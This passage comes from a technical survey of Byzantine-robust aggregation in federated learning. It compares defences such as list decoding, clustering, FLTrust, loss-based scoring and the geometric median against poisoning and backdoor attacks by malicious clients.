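| Level β | Bound e(β) | Output x_β | Distance to higher levels' outputs (distance allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.5 | no higher level | pass |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 (6) | pass |
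| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 (3), 1.3 (5) | pass |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.8 (1.5), 4.6 (2.5), 3.5 (4.5) | fail |

The server outputs 0.2. The failure at 0.05 proves that more than 5% of the updates are malicious. If 5% or fewer were malicious, the true value would have to lie within 0.5 of 5 and within 1 of 0.2, which is impossible.

Passing the check proves much less. If 15% of the updates are malicious, the level 0.1 is too low, and the attackers may have chosen its output, which they could have pushed as far as 3.4 without failing the check. But the bound at 0.2 still holds, so the true value is at least −1.6 and the error is at most 5. The method limits the harm attackers can do when they make a low level look plausible, but it does not determine how many clients are malicious.

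The general guarantee is an error of at most three times the bound at the right level. Let a be the lowest level on the list that is at least the actual share, and let b be the level that the server keeps. At a and every higher level β, the outputs lie within their bounds of x, so x_a and x_β are at most e(a) + e(β) apart. Level a therefore passes the check. Since the server keeps the lowest level that passes, b is no higher than a. Level b passed as well, so x_b lies within e(b) + e(a) of x_a, which itself lies within e(a) of x. Together:

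‖x_b − x‖ ≤ e(b) + e(a) + e(a) ≤ 3e(a)

A variant lowers the factor to 2. The server draws a ball of radius e(β) around each output, finds the lowest level whose ball has a point in common with all the balls of higher levels at once, and outputs such a point. In the example, it could output any number from −0.8 to 1.2. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 2 for every set of outputs. But finding a common point of many balls can be hard in high dimensions, while the factor-3 method needs only the distances between pairs of outputs.

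The extra computation is modest. If each level is 1.1 times the next one down, the level the server needs is at most 10% above the actual share, unless that share is below the bottom of the list. Extending the list downwards adds few runs, because their number grows only logarithmically as the lowest level decreases. A server with 16 clients could try all eight values of f̂ from 0 to 7.

### When the honest spread is unknown too

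The server needs a value for e(β). For a mean, the best achievable error is on the order of s·√(f/n), where s is the standard deviation of the honest values, so a server that doesn't know s cannot calculate it.

Jain and colleagues point out that either piece of knowledge is enough for a mean of single numbers. A server that knows the malicious share can use the trimmed mean. If it knows s instead, it can repeatedly remove the value farthest from the mean of the rest, until the remaining values are about as spread out as honest ones should be. With neither, no method attains the error that would be possible with one of them. The proof compares two cases, which are shown here with convenient numbers:

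- Slightly more than 10% of the values are malicious, and every honest value is 0. The attackers arrange their values so that 90% of the whole sample is 0 and 10% is 21.
- Nobody is malicious. The honest values themselves are 0 with probability 90% and 21 with probability 10%, so the true mean is 2.1.

The samples look the same in both cases, so the server has to give the same answer. Suppose a method guaranteed an error of at most C·s·√(f/n) + 1, for some constant C. Since s is zero in the case with attackers and f is zero in the case without them, the permitted error is 1 in both cases, however large C is. The answer would therefore have to be at most 1 in one case and at least 1.1 in the other, which is impossible if it is the same in both. Replacing 21 with a larger number makes the gap between these limits arbitrarily large.

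The note does not discuss federated learning, so what follows is an inference. Despite what its title might suggest, its result is compatible with the bound f̂/(n − f − f̂), which implies an unavoidable penalty for guarding against more attackers than there are, because the two results assume different knowledge. The coefficient κ only limits a rule's error relative to the variance of the honest updates, while the search requires the error's numerical value. A server that has never seen its clients' data has no obvious way to obtain it.

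In the earlier example with 16 clients, 12 send 0 and four send −1. The server compares f̂ = 0, which gives the plain mean of −0.25, with f̂ = 4, which gives the trimmed mean of 0. At f̂ = 0 the error bound is zero, since the plain mean is exact when nobody is malicious. Suppose that at f̂ = 4 the bound is twice the standard deviation of the honest updates. If the operator believes it is at most 0.1, the bound is 0.2. The two outputs are 0.25 apart, which exceeds the bound, so f̂ = 0 fails the check and the server returns 0. If the operator allows for a standard deviation of 0.43, which is the value if all 16 clients are honest, the bound is 0.86, so f̂ = 0 passes and the server returns −0.25.

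Whether the four clients count therefore depends on how much heterogeneity the operator expects. An upper limit on heterogeneity can replace f, but a loose limit lets attackers deviate more, and a tight one excludes honest clients with unusual data. The limit would also have to suit every round, even though updates change in size during training.

### Estimators that filter until the data look normal

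Some estimators are far less sensitive to the assumed share than the trimmed mean. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested several estimators on artificial data in which an adversary had corrupted 20% of the points, with assumed shares from 1% to 46%. Most estimators had nearly the same error at every assumed share. One method, which uses gradient descent to find a weight for each point, got worse when the assumed share was below 20%. In two of the four kinds of data, the trimmed mean and another method that discards a fixed share of the points got worse as the assumed share rose, and ended up less accurate than the plain mean.

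Quantum entropy scoring, the estimator that did best overall, filters the data in repeated steps. It scores each point by how much it adds to the variance in the directions where the data vary most, then removes the highest-scoring points, half the assumed share at a time. It stops when the variance in every direction is below a threshold. If the assumed share is too low, each step removes fewer points, so the procedure takes more steps but reaches about the same result.

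The threshold replaces knowledge of f here, and it assumes a known honest spread. For n points with d coordinates, Anderson and Phillips set it to

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

on the assumption that honest points follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the threshold is about 6. If the honest variance were 25, the honest points alone would far exceed it, and the procedure would keep throwing them away.

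A wrong threshold can make the estimator less accurate than the plain mean. An earlier threshold, 1 + 3β·ln(1/β), ignores the ratio d/n of dimensions to points and equals 1.69 for β = 0.1. When there are as many dimensions as points, honest data of variance 1 exceed this threshold, because their variance in the most variable direction is about 4. In a test with 500 points in 500 dimensions, the estimator had an error of 20.8 with this threshold and 1.0 with the corrected one, while the plain mean had an error of 2.5.

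When the spread was unknown, Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data using an estimate from the whole sample, including outliers, which can inflate the estimate. They had also tried a more robust estimate, but it was often too low, which made the filtering fail catastrophically. With the simple estimate, quantum entropy scoring worked well on numerical representations of cat pictures contaminated with dog pictures, while a related filter failed at every level of contamination. But those tests set the assumed share of outliers to the true share, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on real data when both the share and the spread are unknown.

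Federated learning is also a more extreme setting than any they tried. Their derivation of the threshold requires d/n to be at most 16, but a small network of 50,000 parameters trained by 100 clients has a d/n of 500.

### Why a single model needs an honest majority

The search and the filters both assume that fewer than half of the samples are corrupt. To see why, suppose that five of ten clients are malicious. The attackers invent a dataset, for instance by label flipping, and train on it as instructed. The server receives two groups of five updates, each internally consistent. It would receive the same updates if the second group were honest and the first had invented its data. Any fixed rule gives the same model in both cases, and that model cannot be right for both groups. A server that chose between the groups at random would be right half the time.

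The definition of (f, κ)-robustness leads to the same conclusion. Suppose five clients send 0 and five send 1, with f = 5. Either group could be the honest clients, and each has zero variance, so the output would have to equal both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

Knowing f does not help, because f is five in both cases. Watching for more rounds does not help either, because the attackers can keep training on their invented data. When they control more than half of the clients, they can imitate several honest populations at once. With 80% of the clients, they can form four groups, each as large as the honest one. The server can overcome this limit only with information from another source, such as clean data. An attacker who can easily register fake clients may well reach this limit.

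### Returning a list of models

A server that returns several models can still guarantee that at least one of them is good. This is list decoding, a technique from error-correcting codes in which a decoder that cannot identify a single message returns a short list of candidates. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant applied it to learning from untrusted data in 2017. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the principle as follows: if a share γ of the data is valid, the list contains at least one correct answer, and its length is at most a polynomial in 1/γ. The list cannot be arbitrarily short, because with γ = 0.2 the attackers can make the server see five equally large groups, any of which might be the honest one, so it may need five answers.

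Liu and colleagues carry this over to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of q models, and each round works as follows:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 entries.
3. The server sends the whole list to all clients. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on validation data that it has set aside, while malicious clients vote as they like.
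4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

An honest minority cannot win this vote, but it can keep its preferred model from being deleted. In one experiment, 14 of 35 clients are honest and q is 2, so the clients vote on three models. The model with the fewest votes is deleted, and it can have at most 11 votes, a third of 35 rounded down. If the 14 honest clients agree, their model therefore survives even if all 21 attackers vote for other models. In general, the list needs at least ⌊1/γ⌋ models.

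A malicious client that the server picks for training can add a bad model to the list, but the best existing model stays on it. The server makes progress when it picks both the best model and an honest client, which has a probability of at least γ/q in each round. That is one round in five when 60% of the clients are malicious and q = 2, and one in 25 when 80% are malicious and q = 5. If an attacker used fake clients to reduce the honest share to 1%, the server would need 100 models and would make progress in only about one round in 10,000.

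Liu and colleagues prove that the best model in the list converges to within some error of the optimum. That error grows with q/γ, the noise in the gradients and the inaccuracy of the clients' loss estimates. The proof requires strongly convex losses, data drawn from the same distribution for all clients, and enough clients to make a failed vote unlikely. With 60% malicious clients, q = 2 and loss estimates that are accurate 99% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of about 109 clients to keep the total risk of failure over 1,500 rounds below 1%. The experiments use 35, so the theorem guarantees little about them, although the formula is conservative.

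In those experiments, the clients trained two models on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes. One was logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and the other was a convolutional network, which does not. Liu and colleagues tried six attacks and compared LiD-FL with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a mean of updates with limited length. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent under whichever attack was worst for each method:

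| Malicious share | List size q | Logistic regression, LiD-FL | Logistic regression, best other method | Network, LiD-FL | Network, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 57 | 24 | 74 | 5 |
| 60% | 2 | 55 | 2 | 71 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 49 | 1 | 58 | 1 |

The other methods already do badly at 40%, where the honest clients still have a majority. The figures for the network at 80% may be unreliable. Those for plain averaging and the two medians match the 60% figures digit for digit, possibly because of a copying error. The 58% for LiD-FL is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 26 points, so at least one run probably did very badly.

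Plain averaging can outperform LiD-FL under some attacks. When 60% of clients sent random noise, averaging reached 62% accuracy with logistic regression, while LiD-FL reached 55%. Averaging cancels much of this noise, whereas LiD-FL gains nothing from a round in which it picks a malicious client. LiD-FL also lets only one client train per round, yet every client has to download and test the whole list.

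The method still requires a lower bound on the honest share, which determines q. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues set the list size from the true share. Setting the bound cautiously low seems to do little harm, however. With 60% malicious clients, they tried every list size from 2 to 5, and accuracy stayed between 72% and 75% under the two attacks they tested. In theory, a longer list slows training and raises the upper bound on the remaining error, since both depend on q/γ. But it does not make the server ignore honest clients, as a robust rule can when f̂ is too high.

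Heterogeneity could cause more trouble, because honest clients with different data may prefer different models and split their votes, which lets the attackers get some of those models deleted. Liu and colleagues gave all clients data from the same distribution and left heterogeneous data to future work.

### One model for each cluster

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MUDGUARD*, also produce several models but do not ask the clients to vote. Their servers sort the clients into clusters and train a separate model for each cluster, without deciding which clusters are malicious. If the clustering is right, malicious clients damage only their own model. Each round has five steps:

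1. Each client computes a gradient, adds noise to protect its privacy, and sends only the sign of each coordinate, +1 or −1.
2. The servers compute the similarity between every pair of clients from the number of coordinates in which their signs agree. Each client thus gets a row of n numbers, its similarity to every client.
3. They compute the distance between every two rows, and treat two clients as neighbours if this distance is at most a radius r.
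4. They pass the neighbour relations to DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that links neighbouring points and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
5. They combine the updates within each cluster and send the result only to the clients in that cluster.

Several servers do this together on encrypted shares of the updates, so none of them sees an individual client's update. With a mid-sized image network, this raised the time per round from 24 to 48 seconds and data traffic from 0.76 to 5.9 gigabytes.

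MUDGUARD has no setting for f. It assumes instead that honest clients resemble each other more than they resemble attackers, and the radius r sets how close two clients must be to count as similar. Wang and colleagues state that r below √2 keeps attackers and honest clients apart. Their proof treats each sign in a malicious update as a coin flip. Two such updates agree in about half of their coordinates, which gives a similarity of 0, and each has a similarity of 1 only with itself. Their rows of similarities therefore differ by 1 in two places, which puts them √(1 + 1) = √2 apart. This argument covers attackers who send random noise, but not those who copy most of the honest signs and change only the coordinates that matter to them.

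Wang and colleagues also tested MUDGUARD against more capable attacks. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 50 to 90 of them malicious, and compared the honest clients' model with one trained by the same number of honest clients alone. With 90 attackers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the honest-only model reached 96.9% accuracy, and MUDGUARD stayed within 3.2 percentage points of it under every untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, the honest-only model reached 48.9% and MUDGUARD at least 45.0%. Ordinary backdoors almost never worked on MNIST, even when the attackers tried to keep their updates similar to honest ones.

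A backdoor based on rare inputs was harder to stop. The attackers labelled handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and the honest clients' model made the same error in up to 9.3% of cases. Such training data look much like ordinary data, so the resulting updates look much like ordinary updates. Label flipping and the attacks designed against particular rules also caused mistakes in the early rounds, when some honest clients shared a cluster with attackers because the malicious updates had not yet moved far from the honest ones.

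Wang and colleagues assume that all malicious clients use the same kind of attack at any one time, and they do not test attackers who behave honestly for a while. They also left out "A Little Is Enough", an attack that hides small changes within the normal variation of honest updates, because, they say, it requires knowledge of the honest gradients. But the usual worst case in this field assumes attackers have that knowledge, and they could approximate it by training on honest data of their own. Liu and colleagues did include this attack.

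Separate models would avoid the conflict in the example with 12 clients at w = 0 and four at w = −1. If the clustering separated the two groups, each would get the best model for its own data, and the server would not have to decide whether the four are attackers or honest clients with unusual data. But each model would learn from fewer clients, and an honest client that resembles no other would get little or no benefit from the rest.

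### Who chooses among the models

In LiD-FL, each client tests the models in the final list on its own data and uses the one it considers best. The published accuracies are those of the best model in the list, averaged over all clients' test data, so they apply only if the clients choose well. That is plausible when all honest clients have similar data. In MUDGUARD, each client receives its cluster's model and cannot choose another.

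Both arrangements suit clients who will use the model themselves, such as phones that predict their owner's next word. They do not help a company that wants to release one model to customers who took no part in the training. The company cannot choose a model by client vote or cluster size, because a malicious majority would win either way. It needs a way to test the candidate models that does not depend on the clients.

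## What a clean dataset gives the server, and why it is often missing

A company with a few clean examples can run every candidate model on them and keep the one with the lowest loss. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) cites a result by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant that picking a good candidate from a list of K takes on the order of ln K clean examples, so going from five candidates to 25 only doubles the number needed.

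Most defences that use clean data act earlier and test the updates in every round. They can keep working when most clients are malicious because they check each update against the clean data instead of other clients' updates.

### FLTrust

In Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains alongside the clients on a small clean dataset that its operator has collected by hand. Each round has four steps:

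1. The server trains the global model on the clean data, as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀.
2. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and g₀, with negative values set to zero: TSᵢ = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖)).
3. It rescales each update to the length of g₀: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: Agg = Σ TSᵢ · ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

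Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0), which has length 2. Clients A and B are honest, and C is malicious:

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| B | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| C | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

The weighted average is (1.43, 0), while the plain mean would be (−7.7, 13.7). C can do better by copying A's direction and sending (3000, 4000). Its trust score is then 0.6, but rescaling shortens its update to (1.2, 1.6), so the weighted average moves only to (1.36, 0.48).

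Cao and colleagues tested what each part of FLTrust contributes, using a version of MNIST in which half the images of each digit go to a tenth of the clients. The full method reached 95% accuracy without an attack. When they kept negative cosines, accuracy was 72% without an attack and about 10% under every untargeted attack. Without rescaling, the model withstood the untargeted attacks, but its accuracy fell to 6% when malicious clients multiplied backdoored updates by 100. A server that trained only on its 100 clean images reached 79%, so the clients' updates added 16 percentage points when there was no attack.

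In the main tests on CIFAR-10, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server again had 100 clean images. Plain averaging reached 84% accuracy without an attack. FLTrust reached 82% without an attack and at least 80% under every attack, including one designed against it by an attacker who knows g₀. The trimmed mean fell as low as 28%, even though it was given the exact number of malicious clients.

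FLTrust has no setting for the number of malicious clients, since a client's score depends only on its own update and g₀. Cao and colleagues report that it tolerates up to 90% malicious clients on MNIST. In their comparison across all six datasets, the limit is lower for the attack designed against FLTrust, at roughly 40% to 60%.

They also state a theorem for any number of malicious clients, but it does not establish that training converges. The theorem bounds the distance to the best model by a term that is multiplied in each round by

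√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2ηL + 24ηΔ₂

where μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, η is the step size, and Δ₂ reflects the noise in the clean data. The bound shrinks only if this factor is below 1. With the step size that the proof uses, η = μ/(2L²), the middle term is μ/L, which always exceeds the amount by which the square root falls short of 1. In the easiest case, μ = L, the factor is at least √0.75 + 1 = 1.87.

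A tighter proof could not cover every case, because FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores. A low score limits a client's influence only if some other client scores higher. Suppose the loss is ‖w‖²/2, the step size is ½, and the clean data gives a g₀ that points straight at the minimum. If all clients are malicious and send the same update with a cosine of 0.1, the server applies it at full length, which multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.15 in every round. If a tenth of the clients are honest and their updates match g₀, the attackers cannot increase the distance, whatever angle they choose. FLTrust thus needs some honest clients, though far fewer than half.

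### Scoring updates by their loss

Zeno started a line of methods that score updates by their effect on the loss instead of their direction. In the simplified form that Zhao and Wan use in their experiments, the score of an update is

sᵢ = a · ⟨g₀, gᵢ⟩ − b · ‖gᵢ‖²

where a and b are settings. The inner product estimates the fall in loss, and the other term penalises long updates. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, client A scores 5.75, B scores 7.75 and C scores −85. A server that expects one malicious client drops C and averages the rest, while one that expects two also loses A.

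Zeno++, by the same authors, introduced this estimate to avoid computing the loss for every update. It is meant for asynchronous training, where updates arrive one at a time. A threshold suits this setting better than dropping a fixed number of updates, because the server has no full round to compare. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule from earlier work, in which the server rescales each update to the length of the server's own gradient and accepts the update if its score is at least −ε. The paper adds that a good ε is hard to find when the server knows neither the share of malicious clients nor the degree of heterogeneity, so setting the threshold still involves some guesswork.

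FedGreed, which Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) present in *FedGreed*, needs neither a count nor a threshold:

1. The server computes the loss of each client's model on the clean data and sorts the models from lowest to highest loss.
2. It starts with the best model.
3. It averages in the next model on the list. If the loss of the average is lower than before, it keeps the new average and repeats this step. Otherwise it stops and outputs the previous average.

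Suppose the loss on the clean data is (w − 1)², three honest clients return models with w = 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6, and a malicious client returns −3. The server starts with 1.2, whose loss is 0.04. Averaging in 0.7 gives 0.95, with a loss of 0.0025. Including 1.6 as well would give 1.17 and raise the loss to 0.028, so the server stops at 0.95. It stops before trying the malicious model, but it also leaves out an honest one.

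*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that sorts the losses into two clusters and averages the models in the lower one. It uses k-means, which assigns each value to the nearest cluster centre and then recomputes the centres, starting here from the lowest and highest loss. If four honest models have losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38 and six malicious ones each have a loss of 2.3, the server keeps the four honest models and discards the six malicious ones.

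However, clustering always produces two groups, so if only the four honest clients take part, the server drops the two with losses of 0.35 and 0.38. A coordinated attacker can also sacrifice one of its six malicious models by giving it a loss of 1,000. That model then forms the upper cluster by itself, and the server averages the other five with the honest four. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that malicious clients act independently, so their experiments do not include this attack. It would not work against FedGreed, which would only place the model with the huge loss at the end of its list.

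Both papers claim bounded errors with as little as one honest client per round, but they omit the full theorems. The clustering paper does sketch the reasoning for a server that keeps only the best model. Let f be the loss on the whole population and f_S the loss on the clean data, and suppose the two differ by at most δ for every possible model. The chosen model has the lowest f_S of all, so for any honest client's model,

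f(chosen) ≤ f_S(chosen) + δ ≤ f_S(honest) + δ ≤ f(honest) + 2δ

These inequalities do not depend on the number of malicious clients. If the server picks a malicious model, that model is at most 2δ worse than an honest one. The same inequalities hold for FedGreed, since its output has an f_S no higher than the best single model's. They do not directly apply to the clustering method, because an average of several models can be worse than each of them.

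The argument also doesn't rule out backdoors. If the clean data contain none of the inputs that a backdoor targets, a backdoored model's loss on that data can be as low as an honest model's. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against backdoors, which succeeded in at most 3% of cases, but the FedGreed experiments cover only label flipping and random noise, with up to 80% malicious clients. The guarantee is also weak when clients' data are heterogeneous, because it only ensures doing about as well as a single honest client's model, which may be poor.

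### A guarantee for any share of malicious clients

Zhao and Wan prove a stronger result for a different rule. They object that the known error bounds for Zeno, Zeno++ and a simple distance filter grow with √(d/M), where d is the number of parameters and M is the number of clean examples. Training on the clean data alone gives an error of the same order. FLTrust's error bound grows in the same way, although in practice FLTrust did much better than training on the server's data alone.

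Their rule uses the clean data only where the clients' updates leave real doubt. As in list decoding, an honest share γ limits how many equally large groups the attackers can imitate, and the differences between so few groups lie in only a few directions. In each round, the server therefore does the following:

1. It finds the p directions in which the updates vary most.
2. If the smallest of these p variances is above a threshold, it removes updates that lie far from the mean in those directions, and returns to step 1.
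3. Otherwise it computes the gradient on the clean data and uses it for the p directions. For all other directions, it uses the mean of the remaining updates.

The theorem requires p > 8/γ. If 30% of the clients are honest (γ = 0.3), p = 27 is enough. The server then uses the clean data to determine only 27 numbers per round, even if the model has thousands of parameters.

After enough rounds, the distance between the trained model and the best one is at most of the order of

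(σ/√γ) · (1/√M + 1/√m)

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of examples per client and σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. This bound assumes that malicious clients are a random selection. If the attackers can choose which clients to take over after seeing all the honest updates, 1/√(γm) replaces 1/√m. No value of γ above zero is excluded, but the error grows as γ falls. The main conditions are:

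- All examples, on the clients and on the server, are independent draws from one distribution, so there is no heterogeneity.
- The loss is strongly convex and smooth. Zhao and Wan expect the analysis to extend to other losses.
- The server has at least 2 · ln(nT/δ) clean examples for n clients and T rounds, where δ here is part of the permitted risk of failure. For 500 clients, 500 rounds and δ = 1%, that is 35.
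- The number of clients is at least of the order of d/γ. Otherwise the threshold has to be so high that the bound becomes much weaker.
- The attackers know the distribution and the algorithm but not the clean examples.

The last condition is necessary. Suppose the honest gradients average 1.0 and the clean data give a gradient of 1.3. Attackers who know this can mirror the honest updates around 1.3, so that theirs average 1.6. The server then receives two equally large groups of updates at the same distance from 1.3, and it cannot use the clean data to determine which group is honest.

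Despite the phrase "arbitrary number" in the paper's title, the server still needs a lower limit on γ to choose p and a value for σ to set the threshold. A very cautious limit makes p large, so more of the update depends on a small, noisy sample. Needing a lower limit is still a weaker requirement than knowing f, and the limit may be far below one half.

In the experiments, 350 of 500 clients were malicious and the server had 50 clean examples. On artificial regression problems with 25 parameters, the new rule did about as well as Zeno and the distance filter, which were both given the number of attackers. With 100 parameters or more, only the new rule converged reasonably. It also did best on MNIST, where the server had 50 images and each client had about 120. The theorem doesn't explain the MNIST result, because the network has about 25,000 parameters and the condition on d/γ would then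 require on the order of 85,000 clients. In the regression tests, the attackers sent only random numbers centred on zero, which is far from the worst case the theorem allows.

### Why a server may have no clean data

An operator who has promised users that their messages stay on their phones cannot ask for a sample of those messages.

The operator could collect similar data elsewhere, but it can't draw a representative sample or check whether an existing dataset is representative without knowing which words people type, which diseases a hospital's patients have, or how common each class is.

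Collecting and labelling the data also costs money. Cao and colleagues say that 100 examples are affordable. Google, they note, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such data, and they suggest hiring people to label digits. But the cost depends on the task. One of their own test sets contains tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. Few people can label these images, and the images are themselves patient data. Employees of a technology company may also type differently from the public.

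The data must also be free of poisoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with the clean dataset or if it comes from the internet. A public dataset would save money, but attackers can download it too, which violates the secrecy condition in Zhao and Wan's theorem. It is less clear how much secrecy matters in practice, since FLTrust withstood an attacker who knew the server's update. An operator may instead try to generate the data or rely on a few trusted clients, but these options require other assumptions.

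### Whether a small or imperfect dataset is enough

The size of the clean dataset seems to be a lesser problem than how well it matches the clients' data. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues varied the size from 50 to 500 images and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains from more. But they drew these images at random from the same pool as the clients' data, so the match was as close as it could be.

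They then made the match worse by drawing a larger share of the 100 images from a single class. The table gives FLTrust's test accuracy in per cent without an attack and under the worst untargeted attack, with 20% of clients malicious. Random guessing gives about 10%.

| Share of clean data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
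| 10% (matches the clients) | 95 | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| 20% | 95 | 93 | 82 | 80 |
| 40% | 94 | 92 | 82 | 73 |
| 60% | 92 | 87 | 79 | 32 |
| 80% | 89 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

FLTrust tolerates a considerable mismatch. When one class makes up 40% of the server's dataset, with 40 images in that class and six or seven in each of the others, accuracy on MNIST hardly changes. But at 60%, the worst attack reduced the model to random guessing on three of the six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, the tissue images, and MNIST with evenly distributed clients.

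The results without an attack matter more for everyday use. On CIFAR-10, a clean dataset with 80% of its images from one class ruins the model, while plain averaging reaches 84% accuracy. The server's own update then mostly trains the model to recognise that class, and honest clients get little weight unless their updates do the same.

In these tests, the server's clean images came from the same source as the clients' images and differed only in class proportions. Mai and colleagues went further and gave the server images from different sources. For handwritten characters in 45 classes, they generated 900 images from a cursive computer font, 20 per class in five rotations and four sizes. The generated images in each class showed only one case, although many of the real classes mix capitals and small letters. For CIFAR-10, they took 900 photographs from STL-10, another public image collection,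 which lacks one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, frogs.

Their server uses the data both to filter updates and to train the model itself:

1. It filters the updates, either by removing those whose cosine with its own update is negative or by dropping a fixed share with the lowest Zeno-style scores.
2. It takes the geometric median of the remaining updates and limits its length.
3. It trains the resulting model for a few steps on its own data, with a small weight so that the model does not overfit them.

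Mai and colleagues argue that while the model is far from its best state, almost any related data push it in roughly the right direction. Mismatched data do more harm near the end of training, so they limit the server's influence. The filter can restore the honest majority that the geometric median needs. If 60 of 100 clients are malicious and the server drops the 50 clients with the lowest scores, all of them malicious, only ten attackers remain among the other 50. But the share to drop must also be set in advance, and a badly matched dataset may give honest clients the lowest scores.

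They report significant gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. This is the best evidence that imperfect data can help, but they call their method a heuristic and offer no proof. The simulated attackers reversed the sign of their updates or shifted their labels, but did not try the obvious attack of exploiting the gap between the server's data and the clients'. For example, if the server has no pictures of frogs, a model that gets every frog wrong has the same loss on the server's data as one that gets them right.

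An operator also cannot easily tell when the clean dataset is unsuitable. If eight of ten clients have trust scores near zero, those clients may be malicious, or they may be honest but have data that the clean dataset does not represent. In both cases, FLTrust builds the model almost entirely from the other two.

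## Aggregation rules that have no setting for the number of attackers

A server without clean data can only compare the clients' updates with each other or with earlier rounds. Some rules do this without f̂, an estimate of the number of malicious clients, but they need another assumption instead. The medians require an honest majority in every round, and clipping rules require a limit on how far apart honest updates are.

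### Why medians are biased without an attack

A median in effect uses the largest possible f̂, which can introduce error when nobody attacks. Suppose five honest clients report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.4, but both medians give 0, so the two clients that reported 1 have no influence. The medians' squared error relative to the mean is 0.16, which is 2/3 of the variance of the reports (0.24).

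This is the worst possible ratio for the coordinate-wise median with five clients and no attackers. When the number of clients n is odd, the coordinate-wise median's coefficient κ at f = 0 is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches the geometric median's coefficient of 1 as n grows.

Adding more clients does not remove this bias. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. If honest values follow this distribution, the median of a million of them is still about 1.26. The paper also proves that in some simple convex problems with no attackers, plain averaging reaches the optimum but medians and Krum do not, however many clients take part.

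They demonstrated the problem on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen clients trained without attackers, each computing its gradient from one image at a time. The medians and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits in the test set, because the model never learned the other eight. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

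The images in this test had been shuffled and divided equally among the clients, so the clients' data were not heterogeneous. The gradients differed because each came from a single image. Karimireddy and colleagues expect medians to be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise from sampling images is nearly symmetric. But larger batches do not help when the clients' data differ.

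### Computing the geometric median by reweighting

There is no general formula that gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approach it in steps. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, call their method RFA, for robust federated aggregation. With equally weighted clients, it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point z.
2. Give each update xᵢ the weight βᵢ = 1 / max(ν, ‖z − xᵢ‖), where ν is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
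3. Replace z with the weighted mean Σ βᵢxᵢ / Σ βᵢ, and return to step 2.

In the seven-client example, with reports of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, the server might start from the mean, 3.6. The next three values of z are 2.28, 1.58 and 1.28, approaching the geometric median of 1.1. In the third step, each 10 has 1.2% of the total weight, compared with 14.3% in the plain mean.

Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps gave a good approximation, and they used three. Whether three is enough depends on the starting point, because their bound on the remaining error grows with the square of its distance from the geometric median. If the two attackers send ten million and the server starts from the mean, three steps bring z down only to about 250,000. If the server instead starts from zero, meaning no change to the global model, attackers cannot move the starting point within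 the round, and z is 1.18 after three steps.

RFA also works when encryption lets the server see only sums. The server sends out z, each client calculates its own weight, and the encrypted protocol returns the two sums in step 3. Three steps then require about three times as much communication as plain averaging. But a malicious client could lie about its weight, so Pillutla and colleagues assume that all clients follow the aggregation protocol, even those that send corrupted models. This assumption is unnecessary if the server sees the individual updates, because it can then calculate the weights itself.

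The server can run RFA without knowing the malicious share θ, but its robustness guarantee depends on θ. The geometric median's distance from any target point is at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. This factor is 2.7 when 20% of clients are malicious and 6 when 40% are, and it grows without limit as θ approaches one half.

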